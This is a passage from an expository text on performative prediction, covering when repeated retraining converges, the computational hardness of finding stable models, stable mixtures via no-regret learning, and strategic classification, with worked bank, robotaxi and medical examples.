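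In this result, repeated retraining converges if √(Cε)·M/γ < 1. Here γ is the curvature of the loss as the prediction changes, M is the loss's steepest slope, and C limits how much rarer any kind of case can become after deployment. The sensitivity ε now measures how much the data changes relative to the average squared difference between two models' predictions. The change in the data is measured by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the squared difference in each kind of case's frequency, divided by its frequency under one of the models and summed over all kinds of case.

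This result applies only to families of models in which the average of any two models' predictions also belongs to the family. Real networks of a fixed size generally lack this property. For them, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for squared loss. If the ratio is below 1/2, retraining comes close to a stable model, and the remaining gap depends on how well the network can approximate the best possible predictions. Their credit-scoring simulation agreed with the theory, but its main network had only six hidden units, so the simulation is weak evidence about large systems.

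Mofakhami and colleagues found a problem where, with the earth mover's distance, retraining alternates between two models however small ε is. The χ² divergence rules this out by requiring every model to produce the same kinds of cases, though the proportions can differ. But if a new driving policy led other drivers to try a maneuver that never occurred around the old one, the divergence would be infinite and the guarantee would not apply.

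### Old data, missing data and outside changes

Standard retraining uses only the latest data. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) asked whether keeping older data would help. They prove that the ratio εβ/γ is the best possible guarantee for retraining on the latest data alone. They also show, in a version of the neural-network setting, that training on the average of the last two rounds can converge for ratios up to about 1.155. In the original setting, they prove that no weighting of past data can guarantee a ratio below half of εβ/γ. They do not claim to have a method that reaches this limit, but reaching it would make convergence much faster, since a ratio of 0.45 would take 6 rounds to do what a ratio of 0.9 does in 44.

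Whether old data help depends on the direction of the reaction. In the travel example, after forecasts of 40 and 35 minutes, retraining on only the latest data gives a forecast of 37.5. Pooling both rounds gives 36.25, which is closer to the stable forecast of about 36.7 because the overshoots partly cancel. The bank's errors all have the same sign, so pooling slows its approach to the stable forecast of 20%. After forecasts of 10% and 15%, it would predict 16.25% with pooling instead of 17.5%.

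A developer can also retrain on all past cases. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves that, with a strongly convex loss, this produces a stable mixture. The mixture picks at random among the successive models, and no single model would have beaten it on the resulting data. After T cases, its shortfall from perfect stability is at most proportional to log(T)/T, without the exponential sample sizes of the 2020 result. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method that needs fewer deployments. Their number is roughly proportional to the number of parameters and grows only logarithmically with the precision required. It is unknown whether the method also uses as little data as possible.

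All of these results assume that the developer sees the outcome of every case. But a bank, for example, learns whether a customer repays only if it grants the loan. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show that retraining only on the observed outcomes can misdirect the model and undermine the guarantee that retraining converges. They propose a different training objective that keeps the model within a bounded distance of the true stable one. Records of previously accepted customers can tighten the estimates over time, if the link between features and outcomes is not too sensitive to the model.

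The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Lee and Zrnic assume that a share α of the data comes from a source that the model does not affect but that may drift over time, while the rest reacts as before. The ratio becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ, so data that do not react make retraining more stable. If half of a robotaxi company's recordings came from traffic that its cars did not affect, a ratio of 0.9 would fall to 0.45. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) relates a similar effect to language models, where earlier work found that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize repeated retraining.

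The drawback is that the stable model now moves, and retraining has to track it. If the stable model moves by at most one unit per round, the theorem of Lee and Zrnic implies that the deployed model eventually stays within about 2 units of it when the ratio is 0.5, and within about 10 units when the ratio is 0.9. A developer whose model keeps changing after many rounds therefore cannot conclude that the reaction is too strong, since retraining may be working properly in a world that is still changing.

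## What can be guaranteed when the reaction is strong or abrupt?

In the example where the forecast alternates forever between 0 and 1, the model is a single number θ from 0 to 1. The outcome z is 1 if θ is at most one half and 0 if θ is higher, and the loss is (z − θ)².

This problem has no stable model because no forecast is the best fit to the data it produces. After any forecast up to one half, the best fit is 1, and after any higher forecast, it is 0. The convergence theorem does not apply because no finite sensitivity ε is large enough. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.51 produce data a distance of 1 apart, which requires an ε of at least 100, and forecasts of 0.50 and 0.5001 require at least 10,000.

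### Where jumps come from

Jumps occur when someone uses a forecast to make a yes-or-no decision. Doctors may treat only patients whose predicted risk is above a cutoff, and schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below one. Two nearly identical forecasts on either side of the cutoff lead to different treatment and outcomes.

Suppose that 30% of a group of similar patients will develop a complication without treatment and 10% with it, and that doctors treat them only if the forecast risk is above 20%. A forecast of 30% leads to treatment, so 10% develop the complication. Retraining lowers the forecast to 10%, the doctors stop treating, and the rate returns to 30%. No forecast is correct once the doctors have acted on it, because any forecast above 20% results in a rate of 10% and any other forecast results in a rate of 30%.

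A jump doesn't always rule out a stable model. A robotaxi might leave extra space whenever its software predicts more than a 20% chance that a neighboring car will pull in. If 10% of drivers pull in without the extra space and 40% with it, forecasts of 10% and 40% are each correct when the robotaxi acts on them, and retraining settles on one or the other depending on where it starts. The medical example has no stable forecast because moving the forecast across the threshold moves the outcome in the opposite direction.

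Real doctors do not all use the same threshold. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 15% and 25%, the complication rate would fall gradually from 30% to 10% as the forecast rose through that range. A forecast of 20% would then be stable, since half the doctors would treat and the rate would be 20%. But each extra point in the forecast lowers the rate by two points, so εβ/γ is 2 and retraining moves the forecast away from 20%. If the first forecast is 19%, the next four are 22%, 16%, 28% and 10%, and after that the forecast alternates between 30% and 10%.

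### Sure to exist, hard to find

At least one stable model exists, however strong the reaction, if the data change continuously with the model, the loss is strongly convex and the parameters have a bounded range such as a box. This follows from the same kind of fixed-point theorem that the economists of 1954 used. With one parameter, a stable model is easy to find. The developer deploys the model in the middle of the range and checks whether the best fit to the resulting data is higher or lower. If it is higher, the upper half contains a stable model, and otherwise the lower half does. The developer then repeats the test on that half, and ten deployments narrow the search to about a thousandth of the original range.

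Models with many parameters have no such simple method. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) asked whether another procedure could succeed where retraining fails. They proved that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a margin that depends on the required accuracy. This holds even with a squared loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters.

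PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists, but the proof that it exists gives no quick way to find it. A coloring puzzle shows how this can happen. A large triangle is divided into a grid of small ones, and every grid point has one of three colors. The large triangle's corners all have different colors, and each point along a side has one of the two colors at that side's ends. Sperner's lemma guarantees that at least one small triangle has corners of all three colors.

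The proof treats every edge between a red and a blue point as a door. Doors on the outside of the large triangle occur only on its red–blue side, and their number is odd because the color changes an odd number of times from the red corner to the blue one. A walk starts by entering through one of these doors. If the small triangle's third corner is green, the walk stops. Otherwise the triangle has exactly one other door, and the walk continues through it. The walk never visits a triangle twice, so it ends either at a three-colored triangle or back outside. Each walk that ends outside uses two outer doors, and the number of outer doors is odd, so at least one walk ends at a three-colored triangle.

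But the walk may be extremely long. A short computer program can specify the colors of a grid with 2⁵⁰ divisions along each side. Such a grid has about 6 × 10²⁹ points, and checking a billion per second would take about 20 trillion years.

For a model with two parameters, each grid point is a possible model, and its color indicates the general direction in which retraining moves it. The corners of a three-colored triangle are three nearly identical models that retraining moves in different directions. If the reaction is continuous, this can happen only where retraining barely moves the model, so the triangle marks an approximately stable model.

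"PPAD-complete" means the problem belongs to this class and is as hard as any problem in it. A fast method for finding stable models would also quickly find Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in a game where no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Anagnostides and colleagues think such a method is unlikely to exist, but PPAD-completeness does not rule one out.

### Why the hardness starts near 1

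The proof rewrites other fixed-point problems as performative prediction problems. The loss is ½‖θ − z‖², and deploying θ produces the single data value z = g(θ), where the values of g always stay within the permitted range. The model that best fits this data is g(θ), so a model θ is stable exactly when g(θ) = θ. Both β and γ are 1, so εβ/γ equals the sensitivity of g.

Now take a map T whose fixed points are hard to find, and set

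g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ)

for a small positive λ. The fixed points of g are the same as those of T, but each round of retraining covers only a fraction λ of the distance to T(θ). If T changes by at most L per unit of θ, then εβ/γ is at most 1 + λL, which can be as close to 1 as we like. The cost is accuracy, because a model that g moves by δ is one that T would move by δ/λ.

The threshold therefore depends on how accurate the answer has to be. A model is δ-stable if the slope of its loss implies that no other permitted model could improve on it by more than δ. For the linear case, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a δ-stable model is computationally hard when the ratio can be as high as about 1 + 68δ, or 1.068 if δ is 0.001. They also give a polynomial-time method for every ratio up to and including 1, where retraining can already fail.

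Finding a stable model can be hard even when the reaction is linear, because some parameters may be at their upper or lower limits. If none are, a stable model is the solution of a set of linear equations. But each parameter can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, so with 50 parameters there are 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible combinations.

A separate bound applies to rounds of retraining rather than computing time. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that any method that learns about the reaction only by deploying a model and finding the best fit to the resulting data may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Their proof relies on a 1989 theorem by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis. In a typical case of that theorem, with an accuracy of 0.05 and a map whose movements change by at most one unit per unit of θ, each additional parameter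 multiplies the minimum number of steps by ten.

Neither result depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis was that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables (*Computational Complexity*, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). PPAD-completeness compares a problem's difficulty with that of other problems, and the bound on rounds needs no unproved assumption.

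Both results concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works for every reaction, though the PPAD result does so only if PPAD problems are as hard as they seem. But the reactions in the proofs are artificial, and nobody has shown that borrowers or drivers react that way.

### Stable mixtures and regret

A developer can avoid both problems, missing stable models and hard searches, by using a stable mixture, which means picking one of several models at random for each case. With a tolerance of δ, the condition for stability is

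average of DPR(θ, θ) ≤ average of DPR(θ, θ′) + δ, for every θ′

where both averages are over the models θ in the mixture. The smallest δ for which this is true is the mixture's shortfall.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo show how to produce such mixtures with standard methods from online learning, where a developer repeatedly chooses a model, sees a case and updates the model. After T rounds, the regret is the total loss of the chosen models minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

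Regret = Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(z_t; θ)

The sums run from round 1 to round T. A method is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T on every possible sequence of cases, so the regret per round approaches zero. The guarantee must hold even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the case, and a population that reacts to the model is no harder to handle than such an opponent.

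If a developer runs a no-regret method for T rounds and then mixes the T models in equal shares, the expected shortfall is at most the regret divided by T. This theorem requires bounded losses but no assumption about the distribution map.

The proof compares the mixture with any fixed model θ′. In round t, the developer chooses θ_t before the case z_t arrives from D(θ_t). The difference between the losses of θ_t and θ′ on that case is therefore an unbiased estimate of their average difference on D(θ_t), whatever happened in earlier rounds. These estimates add up to at most the regret, so dividing by T limits the mixture's average disadvantage against θ′. The proof doesn't need continuity because it compares the two models on the same data in every round and does not use the data θ′ would have produced.

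Gradient descent on one case at a time is a no-regret method if the loss is convex. When the current model has a higher loss than θ′ on some case, the downhill direction points at least partly toward θ′. Excess losses therefore pull the model closer to θ′, and it can only get so much closer. With steps of size η, slopes of at most G and a permitted range of width R, the total excess loss is at most

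R²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

The first term comes from the initial distance to θ′ and the second from overshooting. Choosing η = R/(G√T) makes the sum GR√T, or GR/√T per round.

Farina and Perdomo compare the rates for single models and mixtures. The rates in the table leave out constants and refer to the expected squared distance from the stable model for single models, and to the shortfall for mixtures.

| Setting | Single stable model | Stable mixture |
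|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex loss, εβ/γ below 1 | 1/T | log(T)/T |
| Strongly convex loss, εβ/γ above 1 by a fixed amount | PPAD-complete | log(T)/T |
| Any convex loss, any distribution map | May not exist | 1/√T |
| Squared or log loss, any distribution map | May not exist | log(T)/T |

The bound in the last row requires a method called online Newton step, which estimates curvature from the slopes of past losses. This bound also grows with the number of parameters.

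### Mixtures in the jump example

Not every mixture is stable. If the developer deploys the forecasts 0 and 1 equally often, as retraining on the latest data does, every forecast is as wrong as possible and the average loss is 1. Half of the resulting outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so a constant forecast of one half would have had a loss of 0.25 on those outcomes. This gap of 0.75 never shrinks, which also shows that retraining on only the latest data is not a no-regret method.

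Small steps do much better. Gradient descent raises the forecast when it is at most one half and lowers it when it is higher, so the forecast ends up alternating between values such as 0.49 and 0.51. An equal mix of these two has an average loss of 0.2601, a shortfall of about 0.01. Smaller steps bring the loss as close to 0.25 as the developer likes. The loss never reaches 0.25 exactly, because a loss of 0.25 in every round would require a constant forecast of one half, and the outcome would then always be 1.

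Retraining on all past cases works too. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on. Their average loss is 0.444 after 10 rounds, 0.275 after 100 and 0.253 after 1,000. The mixture also approaches the lowest possible performative risk in this example.

Getting the shortfall below 0.01 this way takes about 280 deployments, or 70 years of quarterly releases. The faster method in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* uses the average slope after each deployment to rule out part of the remaining range, and calculates the weights of the mixture at the end. In the jump example, it deploys 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and so on, closing in on the jump. After six deployments, an equal mixture of 1/2 and 33/64 has a shortfall of 0.008.

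When εβ/γ is at most 1, the developer can average the parameters of the models in the mixture that this method produces to get a single stable model. Averaging doesn't give a stable model when the reaction is abrupt. For example, the average of 0.49 and 0.51 is 0.50, which always produces the outcome 1.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The loss must be convex. Farina and Perdomo explain why with an argument from game theory, in which a developer chooses a mixture and a critic names a single model to compare it with. If the critic goes first, the developer can deploy the same model, and the difference in loss is zero. For convex losses, the minimax theorem implies that the developer can do essentially as well when the critic goes second. This can fail without convexity. One example is the loss 1 − (z − θ)², with θ between 0 and 1, when deploying θ produces z = θ. The deployed model always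 has a loss of 1, but for any mixture, either θ = 0 or θ = 1 would have had an average loss of at most 0.75 on the same data.

This theorem therefore doesn't cover neural networks either. Farina and Perdomo offer their result to explain why common learning methods do not cause runaway feedback loops. It explains this well for linear models that developers update gradually or retrain on all past data, but it explains little about a large network that a company retrains on last month's records.

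The guarantee also applies only to the average over models, so the mixture is stable only against replacing all of them with a single model. In the jump example, a developer who looked only at cases where the forecast was 0.51 would find that a forecast of 0 would have been perfect.

With a mixture, two identical loan applicants may receive different decisions by chance. It also requires people to react to the particular model that the developer drew for them. A robotaxi company could run different software versions on different cars, but other drivers couldn't see which version a car had. They would probably react to the fleet as a whole, so the data around each car would no longer depend only on that car's version. A developer who prefers not to randomize can interpret the theorem as a guarantee that no fixed model would have done much better over the whole sequence of deployments.

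Stability also doesn't guarantee a low loss, whether for a mixture or a single model. In the hypothetical medical example, where all the doctors use the 20% threshold, a nearly stable mixture must have forecasts close to 20%, about half above and half below. Half of the patients get treatment, chosen at random from a group with identical needs, and 20% of the group develop the complication. The average loss is about 0.16. A constant forecast of 21% would get everyone treated, halve the number of complications and have a loss of only 0.102. But it isn't stable, because only 10% of the patients would develop the complication, and retraining would lower the forecast to 10%.

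## What happens when people change their behavior to get a better decision?

The theorems on retraining and mixtures apply whatever makes the data react. In strategic classification, people spend money or effort to change their features so that they get a better decision from a known classifier, a model that sorts cases into groups such as accepted and rejected. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects students partly by the number of books in their parents' home. Students from homes with many books tend to do better at school. But books are cheap, and parents who know about the rule could buy many that nobody reads.

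Institutions often keep their classifiers secret to prevent this. Hardt and colleagues point out that secrecy is unreliable, because details leak and outsiders can learn a lot about a classifier from its decisions. They ask instead how well an institution can do when everybody knows its classifier.

### An applicant's best response

They model the problem as a game with two moves. The institution first publishes a classifier f, where f(x) is 1 if it accepts a person with features x and 0 if it rejects them. The person then chooses new features x′ to maximize

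b·f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here b is the value of being accepted and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x to x′. The maximizing choice is the person's best response. People whom the classifier already accepts don't change anything. The others look for the lowest-cost change that would get them accepted, and make it only if its cost is less than b.

Suppose a bank lends to applicants with a credit score of at least 60 out of 100. A loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $80. An applicant with 52 points buys the 8 more they need for $640, scores exactly 60 and ends up $360 better off. A ninth point would bring no benefit. An applicant with 45 points would have to spend $1,200, which is more than the loan is worth, so they don't try. Nobody buys more than 12.5 points, so everyone who started between 47.5 and 60 ends up at exactly 60.

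### The bank's best cutoff

Suppose also that applicants are spread evenly over the scores in this range, and that the chance of repayment rises in a straight line with the original score, reaching 50% at 60. Buying points doesn't change an applicant's chance of repayment. If nobody reacted, a cutoff of 60 would give the fewest wrong decisions. Once people react, the bank also accepts everyone who started between 47.5 and 60, and most of them default.

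The bank can anticipate this by publishing a cutoff of 72.5. Raising their score to the cutoff is then worthwhile for applicants who started above 60 but not for those who started below it, so the bank accepts exactly the people it wanted. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and followers respond to it. The leader's best choice, taking the responses into account, is the Stackelberg equilibrium.

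Perdomo and colleagues show that strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. To draw a case from D(θ), we take a person from the original population, replace their features with their best response to the classifier θ, and leave the outcome unchanged. The institution wants to minimize its average loss after everyone has responded, which is the performative risk. The Stackelberg equilibrium is therefore the performatively optimal model. A bank that knew the original population and the costs of changing features could calculate this model without deploying one.

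The bank example also has many stable cutoffs. At a cutoff of 70, everyone who started between 57.5 and 70 has a score of 70. Most of them repay, so the bank has no reason to change the cutoff. The same is true of every cutoff from 66.25 to 72.5. Below 66.25, most of the people bunched at the cutoff default, so the bank would do better to exclude them.

With many features, the best classifier can be much harder to find. The search remains fast if each set of features has a price and changing from one set to another costs the difference, as with buying books. The institution then needs only a cutoff on the price. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for costs in general, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues show that no polynomial-time method can find even a local optimum, which no small change would improve, unless P equals PLS, a class of local search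 problems.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method for simple costs on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The method made fewer errors than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the assumed costs were wrong. However, the researchers simulated the spammers' reactions and chose the costs by rough judgment.

### The credit-scoring simulation

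Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender to test whether repeated retraining converges when applicants are strategic. They used real records of 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Each record had 10 features, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Applicants could manipulate three of them: the share of their available credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. The other features, such as age, were fixed.

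The lender used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of default. A penalty of (γ/2)‖θ‖² on the weights θ, with γ equal to 1000/18,357 (about 0.054), made the loss strongly convex.

Applicants wanted the sum to be as low as possible, and their cost grew with the square of the change. For one feature with weight θ, the applicant chooses x′ to maximize

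−θx′ − (x′ − x)²/(2ε)

The slope of this expression is −θ − (x′ − x)/ε, which is zero at x′ = x − εθ. A larger ε makes changes easier, so people move further. ε is also the sensitivity of the distribution map, because replacing θ with θ′ moves every applicant by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. If a feature has a weight of 0.1, applicants change it by 0.001 standard deviations when ε is 0.01 and by 8 when ε is 80, both values used in the study.

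Retraining settled within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. The smoothness β was at least 2, so the contraction theorem guarantees convergence only for ε below about 0.027. Of the values tried, only 0.01 met that condition, but retraining also converged for some larger ones. Taking a single gradient step per round worked for small ε too, but more slowly. It worked even though none of the values met the stricter condition under which the paper had proved that this method converges. In a second simulation, which had only two features, the stable model was close to the optimal one when ε was small, and retraining oscillated when ε was large.

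This simulation used data from real people but assumed that every applicant knows the model's weights, finds it equally hard to change their record, and shifts by the same amount in response. A linear model therefore ranks the applicants in the same order before and after they react. Real gaming could change the order, since some people can manipulate their records more easily than others.

The simulated applicants also benefit from every small reduction in their predicted risk. With a hard cutoff, they would bunch up, as at 60 in the bank example. If the bank then simply counted wrong decisions, the contraction theorem would not apply, because that count jumps when the cutoff passes a group of applicants and so is neither smooth nor convex.

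### Gaming and improvement

In both the bank example and the simulation, people change their features without changing their chance of repaying. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the field, describes this as the usual assumption in strategic classification. But a student who wants a better test score can cheat or study, and studying also increases what the student knows.

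Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference in terms of cause and effect. The improvement that a classifier f brings about is

I(f) = E[outcome after people respond to f] − E[outcome without a response]

If I(f) is above zero, the classifier encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Because I(f) is an average over the population, a classifier can encourage improvement overall even if some people game it.

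The main example is a software company that prefers applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. If applicants respond by contributing more, their skill rises if contributing makes people better programmers, but not if skilled people just tend to contribute more. In both cases, the more active contributors in past records could also be the more skilled, so the company cannot tell from this correlation whether its rule will raise skill.

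Miller and colleagues prove that designing classifiers that encourage improvement is as hard as discovering which features cause the outcome. Suppose a method could always determine whether a classifier exists that would improve the outcome. When people can change only one feature, a classifier can improve the outcome only by getting them to change that feature. The method would therefore determine whether changing the feature can improve the outcome, which is a causal question.

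Using only features that cause the outcome would exclude some useful rules. A test score doesn't cause knowledge, but a rule based on test scores encourages learning if studying is the easiest way to raise them. The effect of a rule therefore depends on how much effort each way of changing a feature takes, as well as on the causal relationships.

An institution can also learn which features affect the outcome from people's strategic changes, as in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020). If applicants doubled their open-source contributions but became no better at programming, the company would have reason to stop rewarding contributions.

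### What stricter rules cost qualified people

A cutoff of 72.5 is best for the hypothetical bank, but an applicant who starts with 63 points would have to spend $760 to gain the missing 9.5 points. At a cutoff of 60, the same applicant would get the loan without spending anything. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average of such costs among people who deserve to be accepted. It counts each person's lowest cost of getting accepted, whether or not that person would pay it.

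They prove that if a classifier is more accurate after people respond than the one that ignores gaming, it also has a higher social burden. The institution gains accuracy by raising the cutoff, and a higher cutoff is never easier to reach. The proof assumes a cost function in which it gets harder for people to move further toward features with a higher chance of a good outcome. Miller and colleagues show in their causal framework that constructing such a cost function also requires causal knowledge.

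The institution doesn't have to choose the most accurate cutoff. At the lowest stable cutoff in the bank example, 66.25, the applicant with 63 points would pay $260 instead of $760, but the bank would also accept people who started between 53.75 and 60. Milli and colleagues suggest that an institution should weigh applicants' expenses against lost accuracy, and will often do best with a cutoff between the lowest stable one and the most accurate one.

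The burden can also be unequal. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled from 0 to 100, along with records of who later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so raising the cutoff widened the gap in burden between the groups. The gap widened more when points were harder to gain. The scores and repayment records were real, but the researchers assumed that each point took the same effort to gain and did not observe anyone changing a score.

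A group can be at a disadvantage even if its scores are the same as another group's. If each point costs one group 50% more, its burden is 50% higher at every cutoff, and the difference in dollars grows as the cutoff rises. A strict rule also affects people who would never have gamed a lenient one. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) found that its gaming-resistant classifiers wrongly rejected some people unless those people also manipulated their features, and it describes the problem as unsolved.

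### Do people respond this precisely?

If applicants responded perfectly to a cutoff, many scores would be exactly at the cutoff and there would be a gap just below it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, looked for this pattern in earlier studies. Lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans, but American credit scores from 2003 show no jump there. The review site Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, so restaurants have a reason to use fake reviews to push their average just past a rounding point. Restaurants' averages show no significant jump at those points either.

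The number of students at each score on New York high school exams did jump at the passing marks, because teachers who graded the exams had raised some scores to just above the mark. The jumps disappeared after grading reforms in 2012. The teachers knew the rule and had full control over the score, whereas students could influence it only by studying. The credit evidence is weaker, because lenders use different cutoffs and consider other information.

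The assumption of perfect responses also affects whether the cutoff settles. Suppose that 10% of the bank's applicants never buy points. At a cutoff of 70, some of them have scores between 60 and 70, and most of these would repay. The bank can accept them by lowering its cutoff to 60, since everyone who buys points has already left that range. But then applicants who started between 47.5 and 60 buy enough points to reach 60. The bank raises the cutoff slightly to exclude them, and they buy more points to reach the new cutoff. If the bank retrains in very small steps, the cutoff rises gradually to about 66, drops back to 60 and starts again. If everyone reacted, it would stop at 66.25.

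Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, under a single cutoff, no stable model exists if even a tiny share of the population never reacts and the rest respond perfectly. In their simulation of 100,000 people, retraining oscillated substantially even when nearly everyone was strategic.

Assuming perfect responses also leads to the strictest optimal cutoff, and therefore the highest social burden, among a broad class of behavior models. The class includes any model in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and lowering the cutoff never hurts anyone. In the bank example, the optimal cutoff is 72.5 if everyone reacts, 71.25 if 10% do not, and 66.25 if half do not. A bank that overestimates how strategic people are will reject more good applicants and make the others spend more to reach the cutoff.

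Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a noisy-response model instead. Each person responds as if the classifier were θ + ξ, where ξ is a random error that averages zero. In the bank example with a cutoff of 60, an applicant with 52 points who believes the cutoff is 58 spends $480 and is still rejected. An applicant with the same score who believes the cutoff is 63 spends $880 and gets the loan.

Because people make different errors, their scores spread out around the cutoff instead of piling up on it. The paper proves that in this case at least one locally stable model exists, even if some people never react. A model is locally stable if no small adjustment would improve it. Retraining may still fail to find such a model, as in the medical example where doctors used different thresholds.

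### Experiments on how people respond

Jagadeesan and colleagues support the noisy-response model with a field experiment that Björkegren and colleagues reported in 2020. The experimenters built an app for people in Kenya that imitated digital lending and paid participants if it classified them as high earners. Participants who saw the weights in the decision rule mostly changed their behavior in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who did not see the weights often changed it in the wrong direction. This is better evidence than a simulation because real people changed their behavior for money, though they were seeking a reward rather than a loan.

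People's errors may not average out in the way the noisy-response model assumes. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) reports a user study in which participants had a limited budget for changing features, and each further change used up more of it. Participants tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The bias was stronger when the model had more features or more unequal weights. The task was stylized, so the size of the bias may differ for real loans or jobs.

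Ebrahimi and colleagues show mathematically that an institution can make more mistakes when people are bad at gaming its classifier than when they are perfectly informed. This happens when qualified people misjudge the rule and stop short of the cutoff, while unqualified people overshoot and get accepted.

More recent work has started to build such errors into the models. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites two papers from 2025 as evidence that people's manipulation differs substantially from what the rational model predicts. It bases its model on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge risks and weigh losses more heavily than gains. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) calls for tests on real people outside the laboratory.

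Most models are also limited to one round, in which the institution deploys a classifier and people respond. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) points this out and discusses earlier work in which people learn by imitating others. Milli and colleagues mention romance authors who used private chat groups to exchange tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Their response to the same algorithm could grow stronger as the tips spread, which a fixed distribution map cannot represent. Drivers who gradually learned to exploit a cautious robotaxi would pose the same problem.

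## Can a developer find the best model, and does that mean steering people?

The bank that calculated its best cutoff in advance knew exactly how applicants would respond. Real developers have to find out how people react.

### The two terms of the gradient

Miller and colleagues write the gradient of the performative risk as a sum, with one term for the change in the model's predictions and one for the change in the data:

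∇PR(θ) = E[ ∇ℓ(Z; θ) ] + E[ ℓ(Z; θ) · ∇log p_θ(Z) ], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

p_θ(z) is the probability of case z when model θ is in use. The first term is the average slope of the loss on the current data, which any developer can calculate from records. The second term multiplies each case's loss by the relative rate at which that case becomes more common as θ changes. It is positive if raising θ produces more of the cases with a high loss. The developer cannot calculate this term from records of a single model, because they contain no information about how the data would change with θ.

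In the hypothetical bank example, the default rate is 0.10 + 0.5p at a forecast of p, and the first term is p − 0.20. Raising the forecast slightly raises the default rate by half as much, and each loan that defaults instead of being repaid has a loss of (1 − p)² instead of p². The second term is therefore 0.5 × [(1 − p)² − p²], or 0.5 − p. At a forecast of 10%, the first term is −0.10, so the bank would raise the forecast if it considered only that term. But the second term is +0.40, which makes the total +0.30, so the bank should lower the forecast. Retraining uses only the first term, so it stops at 20%, where that term is zero but the total is still +0.30.

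### When the risk curves the wrong way

Even a developer who knew both terms could miss the model with the lowest risk by following the slope downhill. Suppose a harsher surcharge makes the default rate 0.10 + 0.9p. The squared loss on any fixed set of loans is still bowl-shaped, but the performative risk is 0.10 + 0.7p − 0.8p², an upside-down bowl that peaks near p = 0.44. A bank that starts below the peak forecast moves to a forecast of 0, where 10% of applicants default and the risk is 0.10, while one that starts above it moves to a forecast of 100%, where everybody defaults and the risk is 0. Because the optimal model is defined as the one with the lowest performative risk, here it is the model that predicts universal default and causes it.

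Miller and colleagues give conditions that rule out such shapes. The loss must be γ-strongly convex and β-smooth, the map must be ε-sensitive, and the two together must satisfy mixture dominance. This last condition concerns any two models and a third whose parameters are a weighted average of theirs. Every fixed model must predict the data from the third model at least as well as it predicts a mixture, in the same proportions, of the data from the first two.

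The bank satisfies mixture dominance because its default rate is a linear function of the forecast. The medical example, in which doctors treat patients only if the forecast is above 20%, does not satisfy it. Forecasts of 10% and 30% lead to complication rates of 30% and 10%, so an equal mixture of their data has a rate of 20%. But a forecast of 20%, halfway between the two, leads to a rate of 30%. A model that always forecasts 0 does worse on these data than on the mixture.

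Under these conditions, the curvature of the performative risk is at least γ − 2εβ. DPR treats the model that produces the data and the model that predicts them as separate arguments, so with one parameter, the curvature is the sum of a term for each model and an interaction term that is counted twice. The predicting model's term is at least γ, and mixture dominance makes the data-producing model's term at least zero. The interaction can lower the total by up to εβ each time it is counted.

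The performative risk is therefore convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining. For the bank, β and γ are both 2, so the limit for convexity is 0.5. The original bank is exactly at this limit, which is why its performative risk, 0.10 + 0.3p, is a straight line. The harsher bank, with an ε of 0.9, is above it. Retraining still converges for the harsher bank, to a forecast of 100%, because 0.9 is below the retraining limit, γ/β = 1.

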